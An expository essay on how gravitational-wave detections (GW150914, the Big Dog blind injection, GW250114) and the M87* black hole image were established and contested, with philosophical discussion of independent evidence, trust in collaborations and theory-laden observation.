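Most signals are too weak to stand out in the data, so LIGO searches for them by matched filtering. Physicists first calculate what the wave from many possible pairs of bodies would look like. In 2015 they used about 250,000 of these calculated waves, or templates. A program then compares each template with the data from each detector. Suppose the data are a list of numbers s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and the template is a list h₁, h₂, h₃. The program multiplies them in pairs and adds up the products:

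s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + s₃h₃ + …

If the data are only noise, the products are negative about as often as positive and mostly cancel. If the data contain a wave of the same shape as the template, their crests and troughs line up, so most products are positive and the sum is large. The program slides the template along the data to try every possible arrival time and gives less weight to frequencies where the detector is noisy. Dividing the sum by its typical size in noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio.

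A burst of noise in the detector can also produce a large sum, so the program checks whether the match is equally good in several frequency bands. It then keeps only events that appear in both detectors within 15 milliseconds and match the same template. For GW150914, the signal-to-noise ratios were 19.7 at Hanford and 13.3 at Livingston, which combine to √(19.7² + 13.3²) ≈ 24. A more detailed fit gave masses of 36 and 29 Suns for the two black holes and 62 for the one they formed. The other three Suns' worth of mass became the energy of the waves.

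The analysts still had to show how often noise alone would produce an event as strong. Nobody can shield a detector from gravitational waves, so they could not record the noise by itself. Instead, they shifted the times of one detector's data by much more than 10 milliseconds, the longest a wave could take to travel between the sites. Any event that then appeared in both detectors had to be a coincidence. By repeating this with about ten million different shifts, they turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of 608,000 years. No coincidence was as strong as GW150914. Because the program had sorted events into three classes, there were three chances for noise to produce a strong one, so they divided by three and concluded that noise would produce such an event less than once in 203,000 years. The probability that it would do so in those 16 days was below two in ten million.

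Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *GW150914*, describe a precaution against the suspicion that had dogged Weber, that an analyst might adjust a search until it found something. The teams chose the settings of their programs using only data from before 12 September. They also ran two separately written programs, PyCBC and GstLAL, with different ways of estimating the noise. Both found the signal, though they used the same templates and the same detectors. A third kind of search used no templates at all and looked only for similar bursts in both detectors. It put the false-alarm rate at less than once in 22,500 years. This was also the kind of search that first noticed GW150914, within three minutes. The template searches that were running live missed it because they were looking for lighter bodies, as LIGO and Virgo's *GW150914 Detection Case* (2015) explains. (Virgo is a similar detector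 in Italy, whose scientists analyse the data jointly with LIGO's.)

### A committee told to object

Before publishing, the two collaborations asked a committee of 15 of their own members to be "somewhat adversarial" and to ask what sceptical outsiders would ask. On the main question, the committee unanimously agreed that the case was strong enough (Whitcomb, 2016, *Report of the Detection Committee*).

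The committee openly said what it had not checked. Some reviews of the software had come in too late for it to evaluate, and it relied on the agreement between several independent searches. PyCBC and GstLAL gave different estimates of the chance of a false alarm, and GstLAL's estimate was much lower. The committee told the authors to use the more cautious figure, and the published paper did.

The committee also considered whether someone had faked the signal. Altering the stored data would have meant changing more than 30 versions of the signal consistently, and the committee did not think any individual or small group knew enough to do it. Someone might instead have hidden a small device in the electronics, perhaps "an iPod nano and some clip leads", but staff at Hanford opened the equipment and found nothing. The committee had no measurement that could completely rule out a program that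 inserted the signal and then erased itself. It thought this "utterly implausible", partly because it would take a conspiracy among highly trusted colleagues, so its conclusion relied in part on what it knew about those people.

### The Big Dog

The collaborations had reason to think about fake signals because they had made some themselves. For the 2009–2010 observing run, the analysts agreed that a few members could secretly add false signals to the data by moving the mirrors. Nobody else would know whether they had done so until the group opened a sealed envelope.

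A strong signal arrived on 16 September 2010. Jonah Kanner, then a graduate student, was on call that night. He recalls in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It* that an alert woke him at 2:40 a.m. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. Telescopes searched that part of the sky for an afterglow. The analysts estimated that noise would mimic such a signal about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper claiming the first detection, took it through review by a detection committee and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room and about 100 more on a video link, they opened an envelope and learnt that the signal was a fake.

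In the test, the analysts found the signal and judged correctly that noise had not caused it. But they concluded that it came from two black holes, while the people who inserted it had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. LIGO traced the difference to the software that made the fake, which used an outdated waveform and had a sign error for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these mistakes, they got the right answer. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that in an earlier test, the fake signal fell in a period of strong ground motion at Livingston, so the standard search discarded that stretch of data and missed the signal.

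LIGO's records of its fake signals were incomplete. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) ran a modern version of GstLAL on LIGO's data from 2005 to 2010 and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. The program calculated that noise would produce such a signal less than once in a billion years. Only the Livingston detector had been running, so the older programs, which needed two detectors, could not have found it. The team became suspicious because a burst of noise coincided with the supposed merger. Neither the public nor the internal lists showed a test within four hours of the event, but unpublished records of the commands sent to one of the mirrors showed a signal at that moment, rising in frequency just as the supposed merger did. Someone had inserted it in 2007 without logging the test.

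The figure of once in a billion years was correct, since noise had not produced the signal, but it had no bearing on whether a person had. The 203,000-year figure for GW150914 has the same limitation, which is why the committee put so much effort into investigating possible tampering. LIGO and Virgo had no programme of secret tests under way in September 2015 and, by their own account, could not have inserted a convincing fake at that time. They found a second signal on 26 December, and the detectors have since recorded many more, including a much clearer one in 2025, GW250114.

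### Ten reports and one source

The unanimous vote on the Big Dog shows the difference between many people agreeing and many independent pieces of evidence. Suppose that a claim starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, and that ten people report that it is true. Each of them is three times likelier to say so if it is true than if it is false. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three, and together they multiply them by

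3¹⁰ = 59,049.

If the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 1,000 and each independent report triples them, ten such reports raise the odds to about 59 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. But if nine of the ten people are only repeating what the first one said, they would say it whether or not it was true, so their reports add nothing. The odds then rise only to 3 to 1,000, and the claim is still almost certainly false.

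Real cases usually fall in between, and even a small chance of a shared fault can greatly weaken the evidence that agreement provides. Suppose each of the ten says yes three times in four when the claim is true and one time in four when it is false. Now add a 1 per cent chance that a fault in something they all rely on makes them all say yes, whether or not the claim is true. The chance that all ten say yes is then about 6.6 per cent if the claim is true and 1 per cent if it is false. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 6.6, instead of the 59,049 it would be without the possibility of a shared fault.

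| Reports, all of them saying yes | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Ten independent reports | 59,049 |
| Ten reports from one source | 3 |
| Ten reports, 1 per cent chance of a shared fault | 6.6 |
| Twenty reports, 1 per cent chance of a shared fault | 1.3 |
| Ten reports, 0.01 per cent chance of a shared fault | about 560 |

The row for twenty reports reflects the fact that sources that are right only three times in four should sometimes disagree. When twenty of them all agree, a shared fault becomes the more likely explanation. Additional matching reports can therefore make a claim less credible if nobody has checked where the sources get their information.

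PyCBC and GstLAL are independent with respect to programming errors, but a mistake in the templates could affect both. It would not affect the search without templates, though a fault in the detectors could. The detectors are far enough apart that a passing truck or a local power failure would not affect both. LIGO once had a second detector at Hanford that shared a vacuum system with the first, and Fong and colleagues left it out of their analysis because its noise was not independent. A false signal in the data from both sites, such as the Big Dog, would affect any search.

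### What criticism adds

If shared faults are the main danger, the most useful member of a group is someone who looks for them. In the table, cutting the chance of a shared fault from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent raises the value of the same ten reports from 6.6 to about 560. The staff who opened the electronics at Hanford did this kind of work. Their search counts as evidence because it could have found a fault, and it strengthened everyone else's analysis without adding another report in favour of GW150914.

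Criticism also changes what people say. The committee's advice about the false-alarm rate made the published claim weaker and easier to defend. A critic who asks for reasons can discover that two colleagues reached the same number by incompatible methods, which counting opinions would not show. People with different training also notice different things, so an expert on waveforms is unlikely to think of clip leads.

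The philosopher Helen Longino argues that criticism does this for a community only if there are recognised places for it, people respond to it, critics and defenders share some standards, and nobody wins an argument by rank alone. LIGO and Virgo did well on the first two conditions, with their committee, checklists and votes, which covered whether to call the detection "direct". But the committee's members belonged to the collaborations and stood to share the credit for the discovery, and outsiders had to wait for the data. In 2017 a group of physicists in Copenhagen used the data to argue that the noise in the two detectors was correlated, which would have undermined the time-shift method. Others repeated the analysis with a better-fitting waveform and found no significant correlation.

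Scientific communities also stop listening to some people. When Weber published a new claim in 1996, Collins could find no physicist who had read it (*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, 2016). Ignoring it was probably a sensible use of their time, but the same habit could make a field miss a good objection from someone with a bad reputation.

### Who knows that the black holes merged?

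A detection like this raises a problem that *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) described thirty years earlier. Its example was a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, some of whom did not know how their colleagues had arrived at particular numbers. The traditional view is that a person who knows something must have good evidence for it. But no author had all the evidence for the paper's result, and no one person could have gathered it in a lifetime. It is hard to believe that nobody knew the result of an established measurement, so it seemed that either a person can know something "vicariously", by trusting others who have the evidence, or the community knows it and no individual does.

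Hardwig thought the second possibility might be easier to accept, because it preserves the idea that whoever knows a thing must understand it and possess the evidence. But it has the awkward consequence that the physicists who built LIGO do not know that two black holes merged, since only the community knows it.

One reply is that Hardwig counts evidence too narrowly. A laser specialist at LIGO cannot check the templates, but she has worked with the people who made them, has seen them find and correct mistakes, and knows that other groups have tested the results. All this is evidence that the templates are sound, so on this view she has her own good reasons to believe in the merger, and her knowledge is not second-rate. But many of these reasons also come from other people. The committee trusted software reviews that it could not evaluate, and dismissed a conspiracy because it trusted its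 colleagues. Still, most knowledge outside science also depends on other people. For example, people learn from others where they were born, and few would say that they don't know it.

Another reply is that Hardwig's two possibilities are compatible. A group can reach a view of its own by an agreed procedure, such as a vote, and its members can then rely on the group as they might on an expert. A physicist who reads the published paper learns from LIGO that the black holes merged. Both LIGO and the physicist then know this, though only LIGO has all the evidence.

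In *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology*, Shieber goes further and questions whether the justification for a belief has to belong to any one person. He draws on Charles Babbage's account of how the French government produced a huge set of mathematical tables in the 1790s. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple steps, and dozens of people who knew little more than how to add and subtract did the sums. The tables were reliable because of how the work was organised, and their users did not need to know anything about the people who did the sums. This fits LIGO well, except that LIGO relied on specialists being able to question one another, whereas the people doing the sums could not have noticed a wrong formula.

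These replies make it reasonable to say that individual physicists know about the merger, largely on trust. Whether they understand it is a separate question, because trust contributes less to understanding than to knowledge. The boy who took the fire chief's word could not say what would have happened with different wiring. If understanding requires that ability, nobody can understand something just because someone else does.

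A single physicist can understand the merger without having tested the detector's mirrors. She can explain why the signal rose in frequency, derive the chirp mass from that rise, and work out that black holes twice as heavy would have reached their peak at half the frequency. But she cannot grasp alone why the detection deserves belief, because that depends on lasers, suspensions, statistics and computer security. Only the collaboration as a whole could understand all of that.

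Some philosophers doubt that a group can understand anything, because grasping a connection seems to take a mind. But Hills's list can be used to test a group without settling that question. Someone could ask LIGO what its detectors would have recorded if lightning had struck between the sites, or how a wrong template would have affected the masses, and the members could work out the answers together. They would have to talk to one another to do this. If the same specialists worked in separate rooms, they would know just as many facts, but none of them could say how a change in the mirrors affects the false-alarm rate. Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, argues that specialists in projects like LIGO can work together because they share a language, despite having different skills.

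A sceptic can say that this is still only many people who each understand a part, and the disagreement may be mostly about terminology. Either way, the members need some understanding of one another's parts. The detection committee could not assess every review of the software, but it understood what a conflict between the searches would have meant.

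## The image of M87*: observation or inference?

In April 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes spread across the Earth, published a picture of an orange ring with a dark centre. Most people encounter the orbit of S2 and the LIGO signal as numbers, but this result seems to be something they can see for themselves. Many news reports called it the first photograph of a black hole, though software assembled it from measurements that also fit many other pictures. A few astronomers have argued that the ring is not there. Even if the ring is real, someone who looks at the picture may not be seeing a black hole.

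M87* is at the centre of M87, a giant galaxy about 55 million light-years away. It is roughly 2,000 times as far away as Sagittarius A* but about 1,500 times as massive, so it looks about three-quarters as wide. It is easier to image because the gas near it takes days or weeks to complete an orbit, while the gas near Sagittarius A* can orbit in minutes.

### A picture with most of the data missing

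The finest detail a telescope can make out is roughly the wavelength it receives divided by its own width. The Event Horizon Telescope works at 1.3 millimetres, and its most distant members are about 10,800 kilometres apart, which gives

0.0013 m / 10,800,000 m ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians,

or 25 microarcseconds (millionths of an arcsecond). An orange on the Moon would look about 40 microarcseconds wide. Nobody can build a dish of that size, so in 2017 astronomers combined seven telescopes at five sites, in Chile, Mexico, Arizona, Hawaii and Spain.

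Each telescope records the incoming radio waves, and a computer later compares the recordings from every pair. A pair does not produce a small picture. It measures how closely the brightness of the source follows a pattern of parallel stripes. The spacing of the stripes is the wavelength divided by the distance between the two telescopes as seen from M87, so distant pairs respond to fine stripes and closer pairs to broad ones. In symbols, a pair measures

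V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy,

where I is the brightness at each point of the sky, and u and v are the separation of the telescopes in two directions, counted in wavelengths. With V for every u and v, astronomers could calculate the picture exactly. But five sites make only ten pairs. The Earth's rotation helps, because it changes how far apart each pair appears from M87, but most of the values remain unmeasured.

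A row of four pixels shows why the gaps matter. Suppose the measurements show that the total brightness is 8 and that the left half is as bright as the right. The row could be 0, 4, 4, 0, which is a single blob, or 4, 0, 0, 4, which is a slice through a ring. A pair of telescopes that measured finer stripes, comparing the outer pixels with the inner ones, would tell them apart, but there may be no such pair.

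Software therefore has to choose among the pictures that fit, and it needs assumptions to do so. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019), in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, lists the usual ones: brightness is never negative, the source fills only a small patch of sky, and the picture is fairly smooth or simple. An older method called CLEAN builds up the image from points of light, one at a time. Newer programs look for the image I that gives the smallest value of

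J(I) = Σ αχ²(I) − Σ βS(I).

Here χ² measures the mismatch between the image and the data, S scores the image on qualities such as smoothness, and the analysts choose the weights α and β. If β is too large, the program produces an image that has those qualities but fits the data poorly.

### Four teams and 49,000 settings

With so many choices to make, astronomers who expect a ring could steer the software towards one without meaning to. The collaboration therefore split its imaging work among four teams and forbade them to discuss it with one another. Two teams mainly used CLEAN and two used the newer programs. When they compared results after seven weeks, all four had a ring about 40 microarcseconds wide that was brighter in the south, but its thickness and the brightness around it varied a good deal from team to team.

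Every team knew what a black hole was supposed to look like, and keeping the teams apart could not remove that expectation. The next stage dealt with this better. Analysts drew four shapes (a ring, a crescent, a filled disc and a pair of blobs) and calculated what the telescopes would have recorded from each, including noise and faulty calibration. They ran three programs on these artificial data with about 49,000 combinations of settings. About 2,100 combinations recovered the known shapes well enough and also fitted the real data.

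This procedure might still have favoured settings that turn everything into a ring. To check, the analysts chose settings again using only the ring, the crescent and the blobs, and then gave the programs the data from the disc. All three programs produced a disc. This result is stronger evidence than the agreement between the teams, because a program biased towards rings would probably have failed. However, all four shapes were compact, at most about 70 microarcseconds across, so the test could not show what the programs would do with a source that spread much further.

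### How wide should the shadow be?

General relativity predicts a dark patch, which astronomers call the shadow, that is larger than the event horizon. The black hole bends passing light, and if the hole does not spin, it captures every ray aimed within 3√3 GM/c² of its centre. The shadow is therefore

2 × 3√3 GM/c² ≈ 10.4 GM/c²

wide, or 2.6 times the width of the horizon. Spin makes it at most about 8 per cent narrower.

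For 6.5 billion Suns, GM/c² is 9.6 billion kilometres. M87 is 16.8 million parsecs away, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ kilometres, so the shadow should look

10.4 × (9.6 × 10⁹) / (5.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians

wide, which is about 40 microarcseconds. The collaboration measured the ring at 42 ± 3.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the collaboration calculated the mass of 6.5 billion Suns from the ring itself. An independent prediction needs a mass measured another way, and astronomers had two. The motions of stars near the centre of M87 gave 6.6 billion Suns, which predicts a shadow 40 microarcseconds wide. The motions of gas gave 3.5 billion, which predicts 21. The ring agrees well with the first prediction and badly with the second. It therefore supports general relativity and the star-based mass taken together, but someone who trusted the gas-based mass could have concluded that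 the ring was twice as wide as it should be.

### The astronomers who found no ring

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, reanalysed the collaboration's public data and found no ring. Their image has a bright core, a knot about 33 microarcseconds away and a faint jet like the one radio astronomers see at longer wavelengths.

They attribute the ring to gaps in the data. The telescopes took few measurements with stripes about 42 microarcseconds apart and none between 44 and 46. Such gaps make even a single point of light produce false peaks around it. For this network, the nearest false peaks are about 45 microarcseconds from the real one and more than 70 per cent as high, so an error could easily be the size of the ring. They also found that the collaboration had limited its CLEAN program's search for light to a circle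 60 microarcseconds wide. When they removed this limit, a core and knot appeared instead of the ring.

They also tested calibration. Damp air and imperfect equipment distort what each telescope records, and analysts often correct for this by adjusting the data to fit a trial image. Miyoshi and colleagues calculated noiseless data for a single point, corrected them as if the source were a ring, and got a ring. This shows how adjusting data to fit a wrong trial image can make them seem to support it. But Miyoshi and colleagues themselves say that the collaboration's CLEAN team began with a point, so this does not explain the 2019 result.

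They add that their image fits the strength of the signals better than the ring does, although it does no better on a measure that calibration errors cannot affect. The better fit doesn't prove much, because their field of view was about a hundred times wider than the collaboration's. The number of independent details in an image grows as the square of its width, so they had roughly 10,000 times as many details to adjust.

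The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration replied on its website with *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*, which attributes the result to "a flawed understanding" of the collaboration's data and methods but does not identify the flaw. The reply also says that the data cannot show a large jet, and cites four independent analyses that found the ring. In *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"*, Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) deny that the four were independent. One used the collaboration's own software, one used essentially its method, and one started from a ring. The remaining analysis, by Chris Carilli and Nithyanandan Thyagarajan, found a ring when it started from a ring or a disc, but something else when it started from a point.

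The critics had a good case on this point. Rerunning someone else's software can show that they reported its output correctly, but it will repeat any flaw in the method. Like the ten reports that share a source, the four analyses were much weaker evidence than four independent ones would have been.

### A ring without calibration

A better answer to the critics uses quantities that calibration errors cannot touch. Part of what a pair of telescopes measures is a phase, which shows where the crests of its stripes fall on the source. If the air over telescope 1 shifts the phase of its recording by φ₁, and similar errors φ₂ and φ₃ affect two others, the errors for the three pairs add up to

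(φ₁ − φ₂) + (φ₂ − φ₃) + (φ₃ − φ₁) = 0.

The sum of the three measured phases is therefore the same as perfect telescopes would have given, apart from noise. Similarly, ratios of measurements from four telescopes cancel errors in signal strength. Astronomers call these sums and ratios closure quantities. They contain less information than the separate measurements, since three phases become one number. The collaboration had already made an image from closure quantities alone in 2019, and the ring had the same diameter. But its program started from a round blob 40 microarcseconds wide, which could have influenced the ring's size in the image.

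Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues also did without a hand-picked starting image in *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87* (Nature, November 2026). Thyagarajan's earlier analysis had depended on the starting image. The new analysis uses a neural network of the kind that generates pictures, which learnt what images are like mostly from everyday photographs. The only telescope data it received were closure quantities. The team finished testing each version before running it on the real data and changed nothing afterwards.

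Across eight days of observations in 2017, 2018 and 2021, the ring had an average diameter of 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds. On the best day of each year, it looked much the same whether the field of view was 128, 225 or 450 microarcseconds wide. Miyoshi and colleagues had found that a single elongated bright spot fitted the data better than a ring once the field was wider than about 120 microarcseconds. The ring was occasionally less clear on poorer days, which may be why other astronomers did not recover it. Lai (2026), in *Conditional Image Diffusion with Interferometric Closure Invariants*, also applied the network to the galaxies Centaurus A and 3C 279, where it recovered jets rather than rings.

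This makes it very unlikely that calibration or a convenient starting image produced the ring. It does less to rule out an error caused by gaps in the data, because every program works from the same recordings and none can supply a stripe spacing that no pair of telescopes measured. New observations are a better test of that. In 2018 a telescope in Greenland joined the network and filled some of the north–south gaps. *The persistent shadow of the supermassive black hole of M 87* (2024) reports that the collaboration found the ring again, and Lai and colleagues found that its size had hardly changed while its brightest part had moved. A black hole should look like this, since its mass sets the size of the ring and the turbulent gas around it changes which part is brightest. A false ring caused by the 2017 gaps would probably have changed size when the gaps did.

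Comparing methods also shows which parts of the picture are unreliable. The thickness of the ring and the brightness of its centre depend on the program used, so astronomers can give only upper limits for them. Even perfect agreement about the ring would not show that it surrounds a black hole, because every method would produce the same ring if a boson star or a wormhole had that appearance.

### Is this seeing?

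The colours in the image of M87* represent the brightness of the radio waves the telescopes received, which the eye cannot detect, so the orange is not the colour of the gas. In 1982 the philosopher Dudley Shapere proposed a definition of observation that does not require eyes. He said that scientists observe something directly if information travels from it to a suitable receiver without interference.

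Shapere's main example was the core of the Sun. Light from the core takes many thousands of years to get out, and the gas absorbs and re-emits it so often that it loses nearly all trace of where it started. Neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with anything, fly straight out. Physicists who catch them in an underground tank of cleaning fluid therefore observe the core, while someone who looks at the Sun sees only its surface. Knowing this takes a good deal of physics, and Shapere accepted that what people can observe depends on what they already know.

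By his standard, astronomers come close to observing the glowing gas around M87* directly. The atmosphere interferes with the signal, but the closure quantities preserve some of the information. The black hole is a harder case because it emits nothing. The lack of light need not rule out seeing, since people say they see a silhouette, or a hole in a fence, when no light reaches them from part of a scene. But the edge of this silhouette is well outside the event horizon. The picture shows how gravity bends light near the black hole, and astronomers infer the horizon from that.

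Doboszewski and Elder (2025) point out in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?* that both LIGO and the Event Horizon Telescope have called their observations of black holes direct. Elder has argued in other work that LIGO detected gravitational waves more directly than it detected the black holes that emitted them. Physicists need a good model of their detectors to conclude that a wave passed, but to conclude that it came from black holes of 36 and 29 solar masses, they also need a model of how black holes merge, which could be wrong even if the detectors worked perfectly. The same reasoning applies to M87*, where astronomers use a model of the telescopes to infer a ring from the data, then a model of gas and gravity to infer a black hole from the ring.

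The black hole is inferred less directly than the ring, but that alone does not make it less well established. Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, argues that direct observation is not always better, and the search for gravitational waves supports this view. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected the waves directly and was almost certainly wrong. A few years later, astronomers found two neutron stars whose orbit was shrinking at the rate that gravitational waves would cause. Long before LIGO detected the waves directly, this indirect evidence had convinced most physicists that they existed.

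Seeing the picture also adds little to a person's understanding. Millions of people have seen it but couldn't explain the ring's size. Someone who can do the calculation above knows that half the mass would give a ring half as wide, which the telescopes could barely have resolved.

### Using a theory to test itself

Physicists use general relativity to infer a black hole's mass from a ring or a gravitational wave, and they also use black holes to test general relativity. Philosophers call an observation theory-laden if obtaining or interpreting it requires assuming some theory. Doboszewski and Elder regard this as normal, since almost every measurement relies on some theory, but they are concerned about cases where the reasoning is circular.

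In an example from Franklin, someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands, so the test assumes part of what it is meant to show. In general, the reasoning is circular if scientists need a theory to get a result from the data and then use that result as evidence for the theory. This does most harm when the result could hardly have contradicted the theory and nobody can check it another way. In Franklin's example, one can easily check the mercury thermometer against a different kind of thermometer.

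An assumption can also be harmless because the experiment could have shown it to be false. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units when he measured the charge on drops of oil, but his measurements could have shown that it doesn't. Astronomers who assumed Newton's law of gravity found that Uranus was off its predicted course, which led them to Neptune. Mercury was also off the course predicted by Newton's law, but they looked for another planet and found none. General relativity eventually explained the discrepancy.

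General relativity enters the two black hole experiments to different degrees, and some of the results are easier to check than others.

| Result | Where general relativity comes in | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| LIGO detected a wave | the calculated waveforms used as templates | the search without templates |
| Masses of LIGO's merging black holes | the model that links masses to waveforms | none for a single pair |
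| M87* has a bright ring | hardly at all | other ways of making the image |
| Mass of M87* from the ring | simulations of gas around a black hole | the motions of stars and gas |

The simulations are necessary because the bright ring is not exactly the edge of the shadow. If it were, the mass would come from dividing the ring's diameter by 10.4. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. VI* (2019) instead divides it by about 11, a factor taken from simulated images. The collaboration's three estimates of the mass agreed, but all three used the same library of simulations, so an error in the library would affect them all. The mass estimated from the stars does not depend on that library, so its agreement with the other estimates is stronger evidence.

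An astronomer studying how gas falls into M87* can safely assume that it is a black hole, but a mass estimate based on that assumption cannot be used to establish that it is one. The image still provided some test of the simulations, because they predicted a dark centre and the image could have shown a bright one.

Astronomers can also learn more from old data by assuming more. Between 2009 and 2013, three to five telescopes observed M87*, too few to make an image. Even the 2013 data fit a lopsided blob as well as a ring. But the best-fitting blobs vary in size, shape and direction from year to year, while the rings stay much the same. With the 2017 image as a guide, astronomers could argue that the ring had probably been there all along.

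The masses of LIGO's black holes are the hardest case. The only evidence about a merging pair is usually one brief signal, and physicists use general relativity to find the masses whose calculated wave fits it best. A good match is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Still, adjusting a few numbers cannot make a wrong theory fit every detail of a wave, so physicists subtract the best-fitting waveform from the data and check whether anything but noise remains. A large error in the theory should show up in what remains, although a small one might not.

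Doboszewski and Elder describe several ways to reduce the circularity. For M87*, astronomers can check the mass against independent evidence or make a more cautious claim, as the collaboration did when it blurred its final images to match the least sharp of its methods. Neither approach is much use for a single pair of merging black holes, because there is no other evidence about them, and a margin of error wide enough to allow for every theory would make the mass estimates too imprecise to be useful.

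Physicists can still work out what a particular rival, such as a boson star, would look like and compare it with the data. They can also look for features that many rivals share. For example, an object with a surface instead of a horizon might reflect gravitational waves and produce echoes after a merger, but searches have not found any. Physicists can also add terms to the waveform that are zero in general relativity and check whether another value fits the data better. This covers theories that nobody has worked out yet, though a deviation would not show which of them was right.

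These methods also show which conclusions would still hold if there were a mistake. If the simulations made the ring a tenth too wide for a given mass, M87* would be about a tenth heavier than we now infer from the ring. The measured width of the ring would not change, nor would the mass estimated from the stars.

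## Inside the event horizon: understanding where no evidence can come out

The light in the picture of M87* comes from gas well outside the event horizon. A gravitational-wave signal detected in January 2025 may carry information from much closer to a black hole's horizon, and physicists have used it to test predictions about horizons. They cannot observe the interior, because nothing from inside ever reaches a detector. Yet they make precise claims about it, including how many seconds a traveller inside would have left to live.

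### The area of a horizon

The signal, GW250114, reached the two LIGO detectors on 14 January 2025. It was about as strong as the first detection, GW150914, but stood out from the noise three times as clearly because the detectors had become much quieter. It came from the merger of two black holes, of 33.6 and 32.2 solar masses, into one of 62.7 solar masses.

Stephen Hawking proved in 1971 that, in general relativity, the total area of event horizons never decreases. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *GW250114*, used the signal to test this. The area of a black hole with mass m and spin χ (from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum) is

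A = 8π(Gm/c²)² × [1 + √(1 − χ²)].

The original black holes spun slowly, so their horizons had a combined area of about 237,000 square kilometres, roughly that of the United Kingdom. The remnant, with a spin of 0.68, has a horizon area of about 373,000 square kilometres, roughly that of Japan. The area grew even though three Suns' worth of mass was lost as gravitational waves, because area depends on the square of the mass. A remnant with the same spin would have broken Hawking's law only if its mass were below about 50 Suns, a loss of 16 Suns' worth of mass instead of three.

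These figures can't test the law, because they come from fitting the whole signal with waveforms that already obey it. Abac and colleagues therefore discarded the loudest part and analysed the two ends separately. They estimated the masses and spins of the original pair from the waves before the merger. They estimated those of the remnant from the ringdown, the fading vibration of a newly merged black hole, whose pitch and rate of fading depend on its mass and spin. The remnant's area was larger than the original pair's combined area at 4.4 sigma, a little short of the 5 physicists usually want before claiming a discovery. Similar tests on GW150914 had reached about 2 sigma.

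The test assumes that the orbit was nearly circular, that general relativity works well before and after the violent part of the merger, and that the objects were black holes of the kind the theory predicts. The last assumption matters most here. Nobody measured an area. An object with the same gravity outside but no horizon would have given the same masses and spins, and the formula would have assigned it a horizon area anyway. A shrinking area would have been a more interesting result, since it would have meant that general relativity was wrong, that the objects were not black holes, or that they contained matter with negative energy. (Hawking's own radiation involves negative energy and does make black holes shrink, but far too slowly to matter here.)

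### A wave from near the horizon

The ringdown comes mostly from around the light ring, where gravity bends light into a circle. If a black hole doesn't spin, the light ring is one and a half times as far from the centre as the horizon. The ringdown could therefore match the theory even if there were something strange at the horizon.

In *GW250114 reveals black hole horizon signatures* (2025; published in Nature in June 2026), Lu, Ma and colleagues looked for a signal from closer to the horizon. They treated the end of the merger as a small object falling into the final black hole. A spinning black hole drags the space around it, so anything close to the horizon must circle at the same rate as the horizon, whatever its earlier orbit. For this remnant, the rate is about 93 turns a second as measured on Earth. The waves have two crests per turn, so they should oscillate about 186 times a second,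 well below the 247 of the main ringdown tone. They should also fade at a rate that depends on the strength of gravity at the horizon.

The team filtered out the three strongest ringdown tones and found a brief wave left over, with signal-to-noise ratios of 15.8 at Hanford and 17.1 at Livingston. They call it the direct wave. Its frequency and rate of fading came close to the horizon's values but did not quite reach them. The team had expected this difference because the gravity around the light ring alters the wave on its way out.

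The calculation treats one of two nearly equal black holes as a point and uses an approximation that holds only near the horizon. It also relies on one event. Sizheng Ma, who helped lead the work, says in Physics World's *Super-loud gravitational waves offer a new way to study black hole event* that the most convincing confirmation would be seeing the same signature in other mergers.

Simulations suggest that the agreement may be a coincidence. Kankani and McWilliams (2026), in *The Direct Wave is Not a Meaningful Test of Horizon Properties*, applied a similar filter to ten simulated mergers whose remnants had spins from 0.49 to 0.95. At low spins the direct wave oscillated much faster than expected from the horizon's rotation, and at high spins it oscillated too slowly, by about a quarter in the most extreme case. The two rates match at a spin of about 0.7, close to the 0.68 of GW250114's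 remnant. An analyst who relied on the supposed link at other spins could wrongly conclude that a merger had violated Hawking's law.

Dyer, Chung and Moore (2026), in *Modeling Direct Waves in Binary Black Hole Ringdowns*, also found the wave in simulations, but its frequency drifted by 10 to 20 per cent and did not follow the horizon's frequency. *Horizon-redshift transfer in black-hole direct-wave damping* (2026) accepts that the frequencies may match by accident but argues that the wave's fading does reflect the structure near the horizon.

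The direct wave looks secure, but the claim that it measures the horizon does not, because we cannot tell from a single remnant whether the wave's frequency depends on the horizon or only matches the horizon's frequency at that spin. Hills's list of abilities includes changed cases for the same reason. A clear signal from a remnant with a spin of 0.9 would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

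### Waiting for an echo

In *Listening to the Horizon*, Prasad, Sarkar and Sarkar (2026) found a use for the direct wave that doesn't depend on this dispute. The strength of the direct wave shows how much radiation should have fallen inwards, so physicists can work out how strong an echo to expect from a reflecting surface just outside where the horizon should be. If they find no echo, they can put a limit on how much the surface reflects.

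The delay depends only weakly on where the surface is. A surface about 10 kilometres from where the horizon would be gives an echo after 12 milliseconds, while a surface one Planck length away (about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which physicists expect quantum effects on gravity to become important) gives one after 292 milliseconds. So a third of a second of data was enough to cover the range.

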